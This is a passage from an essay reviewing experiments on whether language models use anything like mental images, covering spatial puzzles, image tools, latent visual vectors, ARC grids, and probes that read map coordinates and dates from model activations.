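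This result is compatible with reasoning in either images or propositions, even though reasoning tokens are text. A person who relied on mental pictures would also do worse if hurried, and every extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, where it could be using something like a picture. The text itself might help settle the question, for example if it contained coordinates, but OpenAI doesn't publish the full chains of thought of o3 or GPT-5, so outside researchers can't check.

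McCarty and Morales also had models generate an image at each step and take it into account. In one item, the model draws two capital B's, mirrors the one on the left, lays their straight sides on top of each other and adds a small v at the top, which makes a butterfly. With images, o3's mean score fell from 3.13 to 2.77, although one might expect images to help if the task needs pictures. GPT-4.1 and Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash also did slightly worse with images, but those differences could be due to chance.

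The drop is only weak evidence against the pictorial hypothesis. Image generators often make mistakes when combining several parts precisely, and a model that draws the v in the wrong place then works from a misleading picture. A person with a good visual imagination might also do worse if they had to work from someone else's bad sketches.

McCarty and Morales also raise the possibility that spatial imagery explains the models' success. A model might keep track of where the parts are without representing how anything looks, and other researchers have found that even text-only models pick up some spatial concepts. Spatial imagery seems to fit the task better than a full inner picture does, for the same reason that it fits people with aphantasia. But "spatial" describes the information a model has, which it could hold in more than one format. It could represent the position of the J as a pair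 of symbols, as in the coordinate method, or as an analog quantity that shifts gradually as the J moves along the flat side of the D.

More test scores will not decide between these explanations because, as Anderson argued, systems with different formats can give the same answers if their processes also differ. McCarty and Morales propose looking inside an open-weight model once one can do the task well enough. Researchers could then change the model's activations to move the J from the middle of the flat side to the end, and see whether the model becomes less likely to answer "umbrella". Moving the J a little at a time would also show whether nearby positions have similar activations, as they would in a map-like format, or each position has its own unrelated code.

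## Giving models pictures to reason with

If a language model fails at problems that people solve by visualising, and the reason is that it has no mental pictures, then it should do better when given pictures. Generating images lowered o3's score on the letter task, but a picture can fail to help either because it is wrong or because the model can't use a correct one. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to supply pictures known to be correct.

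Researchers have given models pictures to reason with in four ways. An outside program can draw an object and rotate it on the model's instructions. A model that generates images can draw its own pictures as it reasons. Researchers can also train a model to produce internal visual vectors, which are meant to take the place of drawn images. Any language model can also type a diagram out of keyboard characters.

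*Mind's Eye of LLMs* (2024) introduced Visualization-of-Thought, an early method in which GPT-4 typed diagrams of a spatial problem's state as it worked. With these diagrams, GPT-4 outperformed models that were given actual images of the same kinds of problem. The paper presents this as a model using its "mind's eye", but a typed diagram also records where everything is, as a list of coordinates would. If a list helped just as much, the benefit would come from keeping notes rather than from using pictures.

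### Drawing in the missing lines

*Hyperphantasia* (Sepehri, Tinaz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of 1,200 puzzles, most clearly separates making a picture from using one. One type of puzzle, Seven Segments, shows a grid of numbered dots and lists which dots to connect. The lines form a number in the style of a digital clock, which the model has to identify. On the easiest puzzles, which had three digits, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) got 51 percent right, OpenAI's GPT-4o (a 2024 version) got 3 percent, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) got 1 percent, and most of the open-weight models got none.

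Sepehri and colleagues then drew the lines in. GPT-4o's score rose to 76 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 98. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three small open-weight models scored zero, although the number was now plainly visible. This suggests that GPT-4o's problem was mostly in making the picture. The other four failed even with the picture supplied, so we can't infer from their original failure whether they lack imagination. The prompt stayed the same, though, and some of the models may have kept working from the list of dots instead of reading the number from the picture.

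A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored at least 96 percent at every difficulty without the lines. It could have done this without picturing anything. A clock-style 8 uses all seven segments and a 1 uses only two, so a model that knows which segments make each digit can work from the list alone. Sepehri and colleagues left the puzzle out of their later training experiments partly for this reason.

Gemini 3 Pro did much worse on two puzzles that come with no such list. In one, part of a triangle's side is missing and the model has to choose which of four points the side leads to. In the other, it is shown part of a ball's path and has to choose where the ball lands. It scored between 38 and 43 percent on the triangles and between 24 and 32 percent on the balls, where guessing would give 25 percent. People scored at least 89 percent on the triangles, but got only about half of the harder ball puzzles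 right. This pattern suggests a system that is good with symbols and bad with pictures, but Gemini 3 Pro must get some shape information from images. Without a list of connections, it named 99 percent of objects from closely spaced dots around their outlines, and 68 percent when the dots were sparse.

Sepehri and colleagues also trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, by rewarding correct answers on easy and medium ball puzzles. Its score on the hardest ones rose from 18 to 44 percent, not far below the human score of 52, although it had no pictures to reason with and still wrote only text. It also improved from 27 to 44 percent on the easiest triangles, but did no better than guessing on the harder ones, so the researchers were optimistic in taking the improvement as a sign that mental visualisation had transferred from one task to the other. Another copy of the model, trained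 only on the easiest triangles, reached 95 percent on those but 9 percent on the medium ones. It had learned to choose the point nearest the visible part of the line, which works only when most of the line is visible.

### A program that rotates the object

In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) used a computer program to do the drawing. They tested 40 problems in the style of Shepard and Metzler. Each shows a stack of cubes and three alternatives, one of which isn't a rotation of the original. People get about 79 percent right, and guessing would get 33 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) got 50 percent on its own.

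They then connected GPT-5.2 to a program that stored each stack as a three-dimensional object. The model could send a command such as "left:30" to turn the object 30 degrees, and it received a picture of the result. In the instructions, they told the model that it could bring an object to exactly the same angle as the original, and they required at least five rounds because it otherwise tended to answer at once. Over ten runs, it scored between 50 and 62.5 percent, so at best the program helped it solve five more problems out of 40. A later model, GPT-5.4, scored between 45 and 52 percent over three runs.

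The pictures were good enough for GPT-5.2 to use once they were lined up, but it had difficulty lining them up. In another condition, the model could reset every object to a standard orientation, which made matching objects look identical. It then only had to compare flat images, and it scored between 85 and 97.5 percent depending on the prompt, better than people do on the original task. When Hayashi and Hirata asked it to turn one object until it matched another, with up to 12 rounds, it succeeded with only 14 of 80 pairs.

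A smaller test suggests why only 14 of the 80 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.2 was shown two pictures of an object, the second turned by 15 degrees, and asked which way it had turned. It identified one of six directions correctly, and because it answered "right" four times, even that may have been luck. When the object had turned down, the model said "up" and explained that the top was visible. Six trials are very few, but a system that can't tell which way an object has just turned would have great trouble steering it.

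Removing the need to steer did not help much either. In a single run where the model could request a series of snapshots covering a full turn and look for one that matched, it scored 52.5 percent. The snapshots may sometimes have missed the right angle, but Hayashi and Hirata noticed that the model often stopped comparing images and went back to describing the objects in words, for example as a two-by-two plate with an extra cube under one corner. Those descriptions are propositional, at least in what the model wrote, and it kept using them even when the prompt told it to match the shapes by eye.

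Hayashi and Hirata call the deficit "functional aphantasia", strictly as a metaphor. The metaphor isn't very good, because people with aphantasia can do mental rotation, whereas GPT-5.2 had trouble even with pictures it was given. The trouble may come from what it was trained on. VGGT is also a transformer, but it was trained specifically to work out camera positions from images, and it found the correct rotation for 41 of the same 80 pairs.

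### Images that models generate for themselves

Hayashi and Hirata also asked four image-generating models to draw an object after a 30-degree turn to the left. All four returned the original picture unchanged. A model that draws this badly would gain little from drawing pictures to reason with, but rotation in depth may be especially hard.

*MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tested generated images more widely, with five types of puzzle that are hard to put into words. In Rush Hour, the solver frees a red car from a crowded car park by moving other cars out of its way. The cars stand at odd angles and positions, so the solver can't reduce the puzzle to squares on a grid. In the others, the solver chooses the pieces that fill a silhouette, folds a hinged chain of shapes, predicts where the holes will be when a folded and punched sheet of paper is unfolded, or restores a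 scrambled photograph by sliding its tiles. Each type has five levels, based on the number of steps needed, with 30 puzzles per level.

One paper compared models that write only text with related models that also generate images while reasoning, such as Gemini 3 Pro and its image-generating version. The image-generating versions were generally no better and often worse. At the hardest level, every model scored at or below chance. Five doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the paper, solved more than 60 percent of the hardest Rush Hour puzzles with a limit of 30 seconds each.

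The models could do the reasoning that Rush Hour requires. When Zeller and colleagues wrote out the puzzle as text, giving each car's position, size, orientation and line of movement, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people did with the picture. These models did better with the text than with the picture, although most people would find it hard to work out from a page of coordinates whether two cars will collide.

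Zeller and colleagues then replaced the models' own drawings with correct pictures of every step. Scores rose, so bad drawing had been part of the problem. Google's two image-generating models now did far better than their text-writing counterparts on the silhouettes, but only caught up with them on the hinged shapes and folded paper. Correct pictures made little or no difference on the puzzles that need planning, such as Rush Hour.

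These pictures nearly give away the answer. For the silhouettes, they show the right pieces going into place one at a time, so a model can succeed by identifying which pieces appear. The large gain on this puzzle is therefore weak evidence of reasoning with pictures. The failure on Rush Hour is all the more striking because the model only had to notice which car had moved between one picture and the next. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with rotated cubes.

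According to the paper's abstract, image-generating models fail to use even correct visualisations, but this does not hold for all language models. In tests reported in an appendix, GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which accept images but write only text, improved when they received the correct pictures, and by significantly more than the image-generating models did.

*MentisOculi* also compares the length of models' reasoning with the time people took to solve Rush Hour puzzles. People took longer over harder puzzles, and when the image-generating version of Gemini 2.5 received the correct pictures, the length of its reasoning followed human solving times almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect straight line). This resembles the human evidence for mental images, but the model need not have been working through the puzzles as people do. Harder puzzles come with more pictures,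 and a model that comments on every picture will write more. Gemini 3 Pro matched human times less well (R² = 0.68) and wrote no more reasoning tokens at level 5 than at level 3, but it solved more of the hard puzzles.

### Visual vectors that nobody draws

If drawing is the weak point, a model might do better to skip it. People don't imagine every detail of a scene either. *Machine Mental Imagery* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Mirage built on this idea. At certain points, Mirage lets the model feed its last vector back in as a kind of visual note, without turning it into a word.

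Somebody has to teach the model what to put in these notes. For each training problem, Yang and colleagues made a helper picture, such as a map of a maze with the correct route marked in red arrows. The model's own image-processing turned the picture into a large set of vectors, one for each patch, and they averaged these down to four. Training then had two stages. In the first, the model learned to produce vectors that pointed in the same direction as the four targets, and to write the correct reasoning around them. It did this by minimising

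L = L_visual + γ L_text

where L_visual gets smaller as the angle between each vector and its target closes, L_text gets smaller as the model gives higher probability to the right words, and γ, set at 0.1, fixes the balance between them. In the second stage, they dropped L_visual. The vectors could now drift away from the picture if that helped the model write the right words afterwards.

The method raised Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score on a maze-planning task from 47 percent with ordinary training on written reasoning to 58 percent with the visual vectors. But the same model scored higher when it was trained to answer with no written reasoning at all, reaching 72 percent without the vectors and 76 percent with them. The 11-point gain is therefore measured against a weak baseline, and the gain is only four points when the best versions of each method are compared.

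Yang and colleagues got better results with undrawn pictures than with drawn ones. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025), a successor to Visualization-of-Thought, trains a model to generate real images of each step. When they trained that system on their own 1,000 examples, it scored 11 percent on maze planning. Its developers had used 6,846 examples, so it may have needed more training data.

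Part of Mirage's 11-point gain can't be evidence that the model was using something like a picture. When Yang and colleagues left out the first stage, so that nothing tied the vectors to a picture, the model still reached 52 percent. Nearly half of the gain therefore came without any visual training, perhaps because the extra vectors let the model do more computation. The other six points did depend on the helper pictures. Yang and colleagues also plotted the finished vectors and found them closer to the model's vectors for images than to those for words. This is some evidence of where the vectors came from, but it doesn't make them pictorial. It is hard to see how four averages could preserve the shape of a route through a maze, though they might well record some facts about it.

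When the trained model received the helper pictures themselves as input, it scored close to 100 percent. This isn't surprising, since the helper picture for maze planning has the answer drawn on it. Mirage should have scored about as high if its vectors had captured everything in those pictures, but it scored much lower.

The gain also did not carry over to Rush Hour. Zeller and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, with the Mirage method and compared it with the same model trained on text alone. Their percentages correspond to 85 of 150 puzzles solved with the visual vectors and 88 without. For a similar method, Latent Sketchpad, the figures were 50 with and 63 without.

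A more direct test is to change the vectors and see whether the answer changes. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) applies this test to four other systems that reason with undrawn visual vectors. For each system, at least one way of replacing the vectors with uninformative ones left accuracy roughly the same. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) likewise found that disturbing the vectors barely affected the answers, and that the vectors held little visual information and were all much alike. Having a model describe the imagined scene in words instead worked significantly better. Neither result rules out that Mirage's own vectors contribute to its answers, since its first training stage clearly mattered. But a system can improve after training with pictures and still make almost no use of the visual vectors it produces.

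### The same puzzles as text and as images

All of these experiments add pictures to a problem. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) instead changed the form of the problem. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles on grids of coloured squares. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects.

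The models received each puzzle either as an image or as rows of digits, one digit per colour. In both cases, they had to state the rule and give the finished grid as digits. People saw images and filled in the grid with an editing tool. Beger and colleagues ran the models with and without the ability to write and run Python programs. The table gives percentages at medium reasoning effort. The last column shows how often a model with images and Python stated the rule the puzzle's designers intended.

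| Who took the test | Text | Image | Text, with Python | Image, with Python | Intended rule from image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| People | n/a | 73.0 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Accuracy collapsed even though the images were correct and contained everything the models needed. An earlier study of the same puzzles, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), found that GPT-4 did substantially worse with images than with text.

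The rules the models stated show that they understood more of the images than their scores suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. It often seems to have worked out the rule without being able to produce an exact grid of digits, and a single wrong square counted as failure. The models had particular trouble working out how many rows and columns an image contained. Python helped o3 with this by letting it write a program to analyse the image and help turn it into numbers, which raised its score fivefold. GPT-5.2 had gained little from a program that supplied more pictures.

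When the puzzles were given as text, about 27 percent of o3's correct grids (again with Python) came with a rule that was wrong or that worked for reasons the designers hadn't intended. The figure for people was about 7 percent, although Beger and colleagues could not classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave with correct answers. On the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the digit that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. The digits were arbitrary, and someone looking at the coloured grid would have no reason to rank red above blue. People's rules also used words such as "object" and "shape" more often, while the models' rules referred to cells, rows and values. This is consistent with the models reasoning over the symbols they were given, but people might use the same shortcuts if they saw only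 digits, which nobody has tested.

A model's stated rule matched its grid in over 90 percent of the cases checked. This makes the rule a fair summary of the answer, but it doesn't show that the model reached the answer by following the rule.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, examined the activations of open-weight models on 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, all presented as text. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 percent of the test grids. It scored 83 percent on puzzles about the centre of a grid and 33 percent on counting, so text input did not make spatial relations especially hard for it. Activations for different puzzles clustered by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removal or movement, even when the rules and grids looked quite different. A representation that stays similar across such different grids is abstract in some of the ways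 a proposition is. But the clusters don't show how a model represents the distance an object moves, which it could store as a symbol or as a quantity that grows with the distance.

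## Colour, direction and maps learned from text

Researchers can most easily tell whether a model represents a distance as a symbol or as a quantity when they already know the true layout. Cities have coordinates, compass directions have fixed angles, and every colour on a screen has a code of three numbers. A text-only model has no access to colours or cities, but its training text describes both at length. The model could have learned only separate facts from that text, such as that navy is a kind of blue, or it could have arranged the facts into something like a map.

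### Pointing a model north

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model can attach a whole set of related words to a new layout after seeing a few examples. They compare the task to being lost in the woods. Someone who learns which way is north can work out which way is south. If a stranger points east and calls it north, they will conclude that south is to the west, because they know how the directions relate.

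They tested GPT-3 and four sizes of its predecessor, GPT-2, all trained only on text. Each prompt contained 20 small grids of zeros with a single 1, and a word for where the 1 was. A final grid came without a word, and the model had to supply it. With one example instead of 20, a prompt looks like this:

```
World:
[0. 0. 1.]
[0. 0. 0.]
[0. 0. 0.]
Answer: northeast

World:
[0. 0. 0. 0.]
[0. 0. 0. 0.]
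[0. 0. 0. 1.]
Answer:
```

For this last grid, GPT-3 answered "southeast", the largest GPT-2 answered "south" and the smallest answered "world".

In the easier test, the examples covered all eight compass directions and only the final grid was new. GPT-3 got 43 percent right, while the GPT-2 models did no better than chance, which is about 13 percent. In the harder test, the examples left out some of the directions. They might include only north, east and northeast, for instance, when the answer for the final grid was south, west or southwest.

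Patel and Pavlick repeated the tests in altered worlds, in case GPT-3 had memorised web pages that pair grids with direction words. In a rotated world, they turned the whole compass by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which preserves all the relations among the directions but means that "north" might describe a 1 on the right-hand side. In a shuffled world, they assigned the words at random, which destroys those relations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for words left out of the examples, along with the results of a similar test on colours.

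| Model | Compass, true | Compass, rotated | Compass, shuffled | Colours, true | Colours, rotated | Colours, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 11 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 10 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 13 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 13 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 30 | 29 | 8 | 23 | 21 | 11 |

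GPT-3 did almost as well on a rotated compass as on the true one, and much worse on a shuffled one. Memorised pairs of grids and words can't explain this pattern, so GPT-3 must have been using some information about how the directions relate to each other. But it scored only 30 percent, while the person in the woods would get nearly everything right.

GPT-3 also failed a version that sounds easier. When the examples showed only north, south, east and west, it labelled the four directions in between correctly 12 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A map should make this simple because northeast lies between north and east, and so should rules for combining symbols, because the word "northeast" combines the other two. The failure therefore isn't evidence for either format, and GPT-3 may have treated the four directions in the examples as the only allowed answers.

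### Naming colours from their codes

A screen mixes each colour from red, green and blue light, and a colour's code gives the strength of each on a scale from 0 to 255. Pure red is (255, 0, 0). The codes place every colour at a point inside a cube, and the distance between two colours is

d = √((r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

Patel and Pavlick used 367 named colours. Each prompt gave the codes and names of six primary and secondary colours, plus 57 others from one region of the cube, such as shades of red within a distance of 150 from pure red. GPT-3 then had to name colours from elsewhere in the cube, such as navy blue.

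GPT-3 got 23 percent right. The paper's text gives a score of over 40 percent, but that figure matches a different test, in which the examples came from all over the cube. The scoring counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". When only the full name counted, GPT-3 scored about 19 percent. The looser rule probably explains why it scored 11 percent in a shuffled world, because a common word like "blue" or "pink" is part of many colour names. The evidence for a colour layout is therefore the gap between 11 and 23 percent.

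The wrong answers provide some further support. On average, GPT-3's answers were 96 units from the right colour, compared with 175 for a colour name picked at random. It called dark red "wine", which is only 77 units away, but it also called cerulean, a shade of blue, "violet", which is 263 units away. When the prompt contained no examples, it named only 7.3 percent of colours correctly, so it had not simply memorised a table of codes, or at least could not recall one unaided.

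These results are good evidence that GPT-3 had learned relations among colours and directions from text. They are much weaker evidence about the format of that knowledge. Anderson's problem applies here too, because a few propositions would be enough for the compass: north is opposite south, east is opposite west, and east is a quarter turn clockwise from north. Colours would need many more propositions, but the colour codes are text, and Patel and Pavlick concede that a rough sense of which numbers are close together may be enough to tell the colours apart.

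In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues had already compared how colour words are arranged in models' internal representations with how people arrange the colours by visual similarity. They found that the two arrangements broadly agreed. The exceptions included "orange" and "violet", which also name a fruit and a flower.

### Reading coordinates out of the activations

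Places allow a more demanding test, because there are tens of thousands of them and each has an exact latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran nearly 40,000 place names through Llama 2, a family of text-only models that Meta released in 2023. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name, which for the largest model is a list of 8,192 numbers. They then fitted a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

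latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₈₁₉₂a₈₁₉₂

Here a₁ is the first number in the list and w₁ is its weight. A second set of weights gives the longitude. To choose the weights, Gurnee and Tegmark gave the probe the true coordinates of some of the places and minimised

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A contains the activations for every place, Y the true coordinates and W the weights. The first term measures how far off the probe's estimates are. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents in the data, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They then tested the probe on places it had not been fitted to. Llama 2 doesn't change during any of this, and it doesn't have to answer any questions about geography.

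The probe has to be simple for the result to mean much, because an elaborate probe could compute the latitude from information scattered across the activations, whereas a weighted sum can only add up what is already there. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a more flexible, nonlinear probe, and it did hardly any better.

They repeated the procedure with dates. The table gives the linear probes' R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always giving the average.

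| What the names refer to | Number of names | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
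| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The estimates improved over roughly the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. They were worst for New York City, where many of the names belong to obscure schools, churches and bridges.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model could produce a high score, such as the 0.911 for the whole world, without having a map. Suppose the activations for a city record only which country it is in, with one marker per country. The probe could then give the Japan marker weights equal to the coordinates of central Japan. This would put Osaka and Sapporo in the same spot, which is a small error on a world map. The model would hold only propositions such as IN(Osaka, Japan), and the probe would have learned the geography from the coordinates that the researchers gave it.

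To check for this, they fitted probes with an entire country left out, then tested them on it. They measured the error for each place as the percentage of places whose estimated positions were closer to its true location than its own estimate was. Random estimates would give an error of 50 percent. For the largest model, the average error was 7 percent when no country was left out and 16 percent for places in the left-out country. Leaving out American states raised the error from 12 to 19 percent, and leaving out New York boroughs raised it from 26 to 43 percent, which is close to random.

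When a country was left out of the probes' training data, they tended to put it in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. The evidence does seem weak, because markers for larger regions could produce the same result. If the activations for Bangkok include a marker for Southeast Asia, a probe fitted to places in Vietnam and Malaysia would put Bangkok in about the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark guess that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest ones. Such a system would partly resemble both a map and a list of regions.

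### Whether the model uses the map

A common objection to probes is that the model may never use what they find. Gurnee and Tegmark accept this objection, so they looked for individual neurons, the small units inside each layer, whose weights closely matched the probe's direction. They found several that responded strongly to where a place is or when something happened.

They then changed the values of some of these neurons. In the smallest Llama 2, they set one time neuron to a series of fixed values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous song, film or book was written. The sentence stopped after "19", and for all three works, changing the neuron's value could change the decade the model predicted.

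For places, they switched neurons off instead. Without one space neuron, the model became much worse at predicting "Europe" in a passage that described Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 1.97, which on the usual logarithmic scale means that the right word became about seven times less likely. The passage comes from a list of the ten most affected, so this is one of the largest effects they found.

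These experiments answer the objection better for dates than for places. A neuron that helps the model write "Europe" might only mark which continent something is in, which is the membership problem on a larger scale. A better test would shift the activations for Lyon northwards along the direction the probe found and check whether the model then puts Lyon north of Dijon. Switching a neuron off can't test this, because it removes information without supplying a different location.

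### Maps made from word statistics

A second objection is that the layout may only reflect which words tend to appear together. Texts that mention Osaka often mention Kyoto but seldom Lima. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) notes that models built purely from such co-occurrences can recover some properties of geographical maps. Psychologists have known this since at least 2009, well before large language models. In a 2012 study, Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh found the spatial structure of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

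Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. This is true, but a bigger and more accurate layout could still come from the same source. Their results suggest that the amount of text matters a great deal. The older Pythia models did much worse than Llama 2, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

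A better reply is that a model could condense word statistics into coordinates, as with the distances on Kosslyn's island, instead of keeping them as separate associations. It could then directly compare two small towns that no text mentions together. With only separate associations, it would have little to go on except other places that appear with both towns.

The objection still has force for another reason: a model can have an abstract representation but rely mostly on associations. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 people and 46 language models about everyday situations. In one type of problem, Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around. Chicago is still north of him. Another version replaces Chicago with a painting. The answer is the same, and a system with an abstract idea of "north of" should find both equally easy.

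People got 64 percent right for distant things such as cities and 58 percent for nearby things such as paintings. Gemma 4 12B, the Google model whose answers best matched people's, also did worse on nearby things, for which it preferred the wrong answer on average. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a city brings to mind an outdoor scene in which compass directions stay fixed, while a painting brings to mind a room, where hardly anyone thinks about north.

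They then looked inside models for neurons that responded to a problem's structure and neurons that responded to its particular content, and disturbed both kinds. The models had both, but the content-sensitive neurons did disproportionately more to make their answers resemble people's. This undermines the inference that a model that has a map answers by using it. Abstract representations may still help models get the right answer. Over the whole test, DeepSeek R1 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 87, compared with 71 for people, and these stronger models resembled people less.

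Another recent test, *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026), has models follow routes through grids given as text. Accuracy fell as routes gained steps, but much less when the instructions used compass directions instead of the traveller's own left and right. The remaining errors with compass directions were often calculation mistakes. A model could follow a compass route by adding and subtracting coordinates, whereas "left" refers to a different compass direction after every turn. So newer models can do much more with grids than GPT-3 could, but they may do it with written arithmetic rather than an internal layout of the grid.

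### Feeding images to a model that has only read

Colours and coordinates come with numbers that researchers can type into a prompt, but most of what things look like does not. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, found a way to test a text-only model on photographs. They used GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, and froze it, meaning that they left every parameter unchanged. They also froze an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into vectors. Between the two they placed a single linear map, which works as follows:

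1. The encoder turns the photograph into a set of vectors. One encoder, CLIP, produces 144 of them, each with 3,072 numbers.
2. The linear map converts each into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size that GPT-J takes in for a token. These vectors don't correspond to any actual words.
3. GPT-J receives the vectors, followed by the words "A picture of", and continues the text.

The researchers trained only the linear map, using captioned photographs, to produce vectors that led GPT-J to write the right caption. The resulting system described images and answered questions about them roughly as well as systems whose developers had also adjusted the language model or the encoder.

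Since GPT-J never changed, any information in it about elephants came from text. A linear map can stretch, rotate and combine the encoder's vectors, but it can't apply a separate rule to each kind of picture. Merullo and colleagues therefore argue that the two networks must organise concepts in similar ways, because such a simple map would not work otherwise.

This is a reasonable argument, but "a single linear map" makes the link sound smaller than it is. For CLIP, the map has 3,072 × 4,096 weights, or about 12.6 million, which gives it a lot of capacity to learn which images go with which words. CLIP was also trained on captioned pictures, so language had already shaped its vectors.

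Merullo and colleagues tried two other encoders partly for this reason. One had learned to sort pictures into named categories. The other, BEIT, had learned only to fill in missing parts of images, with no contact with language. All three encoders were equally good at conveying general properties, such as whether an animal was large or small. But BEIT was worse at conveying exactly what something was, such as whether an animal was a hippo or an elephant, and in one case it conveyed a tennis racket as a baseball bat.

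The BEIT result is the most informative because it shows some agreement between a network trained only on text and one trained only on images. It also hints at what GPT-J receives. A racket and a bat have different outlines, but people swing both at a ball. The mistake is easier to understand if GPT-J received something like a rough category than if it received a picture, though a single example can't establish this. GPT-J may also have filled in details itself. If it recognises a beach, it may mention a sandcastle whether or not the photograph shows one.

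Other researchers soon extended the approach. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) describes a system that uses linear layers to link a frozen language model and a frozen visual model, both from images to text and from text to images. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a philosophical paper, says that the larger a language model is, the more its arrangement of concepts seems to resemble that of computer vision models. This suggests that the agreement Merullo and colleagues found was not peculiar to GPT-J.

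How much practical visual knowledge a model can get from text is less clear. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) asked people and models to choose a substitute for a missing tool. One question was how to take a hot cake out of an oven without mittens, using a balloon, a saucepan lid, a beach towel or a chef's hat. In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 scored 47 percentage points below people on average. GPT-4o got 85 percent right when it evaluated the objects one by one, within a point of the human score. When asked how they had solved the problems, 65 percent of the people said they had visualised them.

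GPT-4o, unlike GPT-3.5, had also trained on images, but this may not explain why it did better. It was a stronger model in many other ways, and it scored about the same whether it was given the objects as words or as pictures. The experiment did not test whether an equally strong text-only model would choose the towel, and the same comparison is missing for the letter-assembly task.

### Why a model's design can't settle the matter

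Ellie Pavlick, who co-wrote the studies of grids and photographs, used them in a broader argument in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023). Critics often say that language models can't understand language because they are networks without symbols, or because they lack grounding, a tie between words and the things they refer to. Pavlick replies that researchers can't infer either problem from how a model is built or trained, and have to examine what it has learned. She also says that nobody can claim language models resemble human minds until researchers know how the models work inside.

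She points out that even the best-known critics of networks granted that a network could implement a system of symbols. In 1988 two of them, Jerry Fodor and Pylyshyn (the opponent of mental pictures), argued that networks fail to explain the systematic way people think. For example, anyone who can understand "Jo loves Sam" can also understand "Sam loves Jo", because both are built from the same parts. The remaining question is whether networks learn to implement a system of symbols without anyone building it in.

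Pavlick and Charles Lovering tested this with networks that classify images. They gave made-up names such as "dax" to patterns that combined a shape, a layout and a line style, and trained the networks only on the names. The networks still developed a separate representation of each of the three features. They represented a circle the same way in a "dax" as in a "wix", and the researchers could remove the information about shape without damaging the information about layout. Symbols require reusable, separable parts, but Pavlick acknowledges that evidence for their other requirements, such as logical inference, was still missing. She and Khandelwal have since studied how models combine facts.

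She also insists that such a representation must have a causal role, a standard Gurnee and Tegmark tried to meet with the model neurons they studied.

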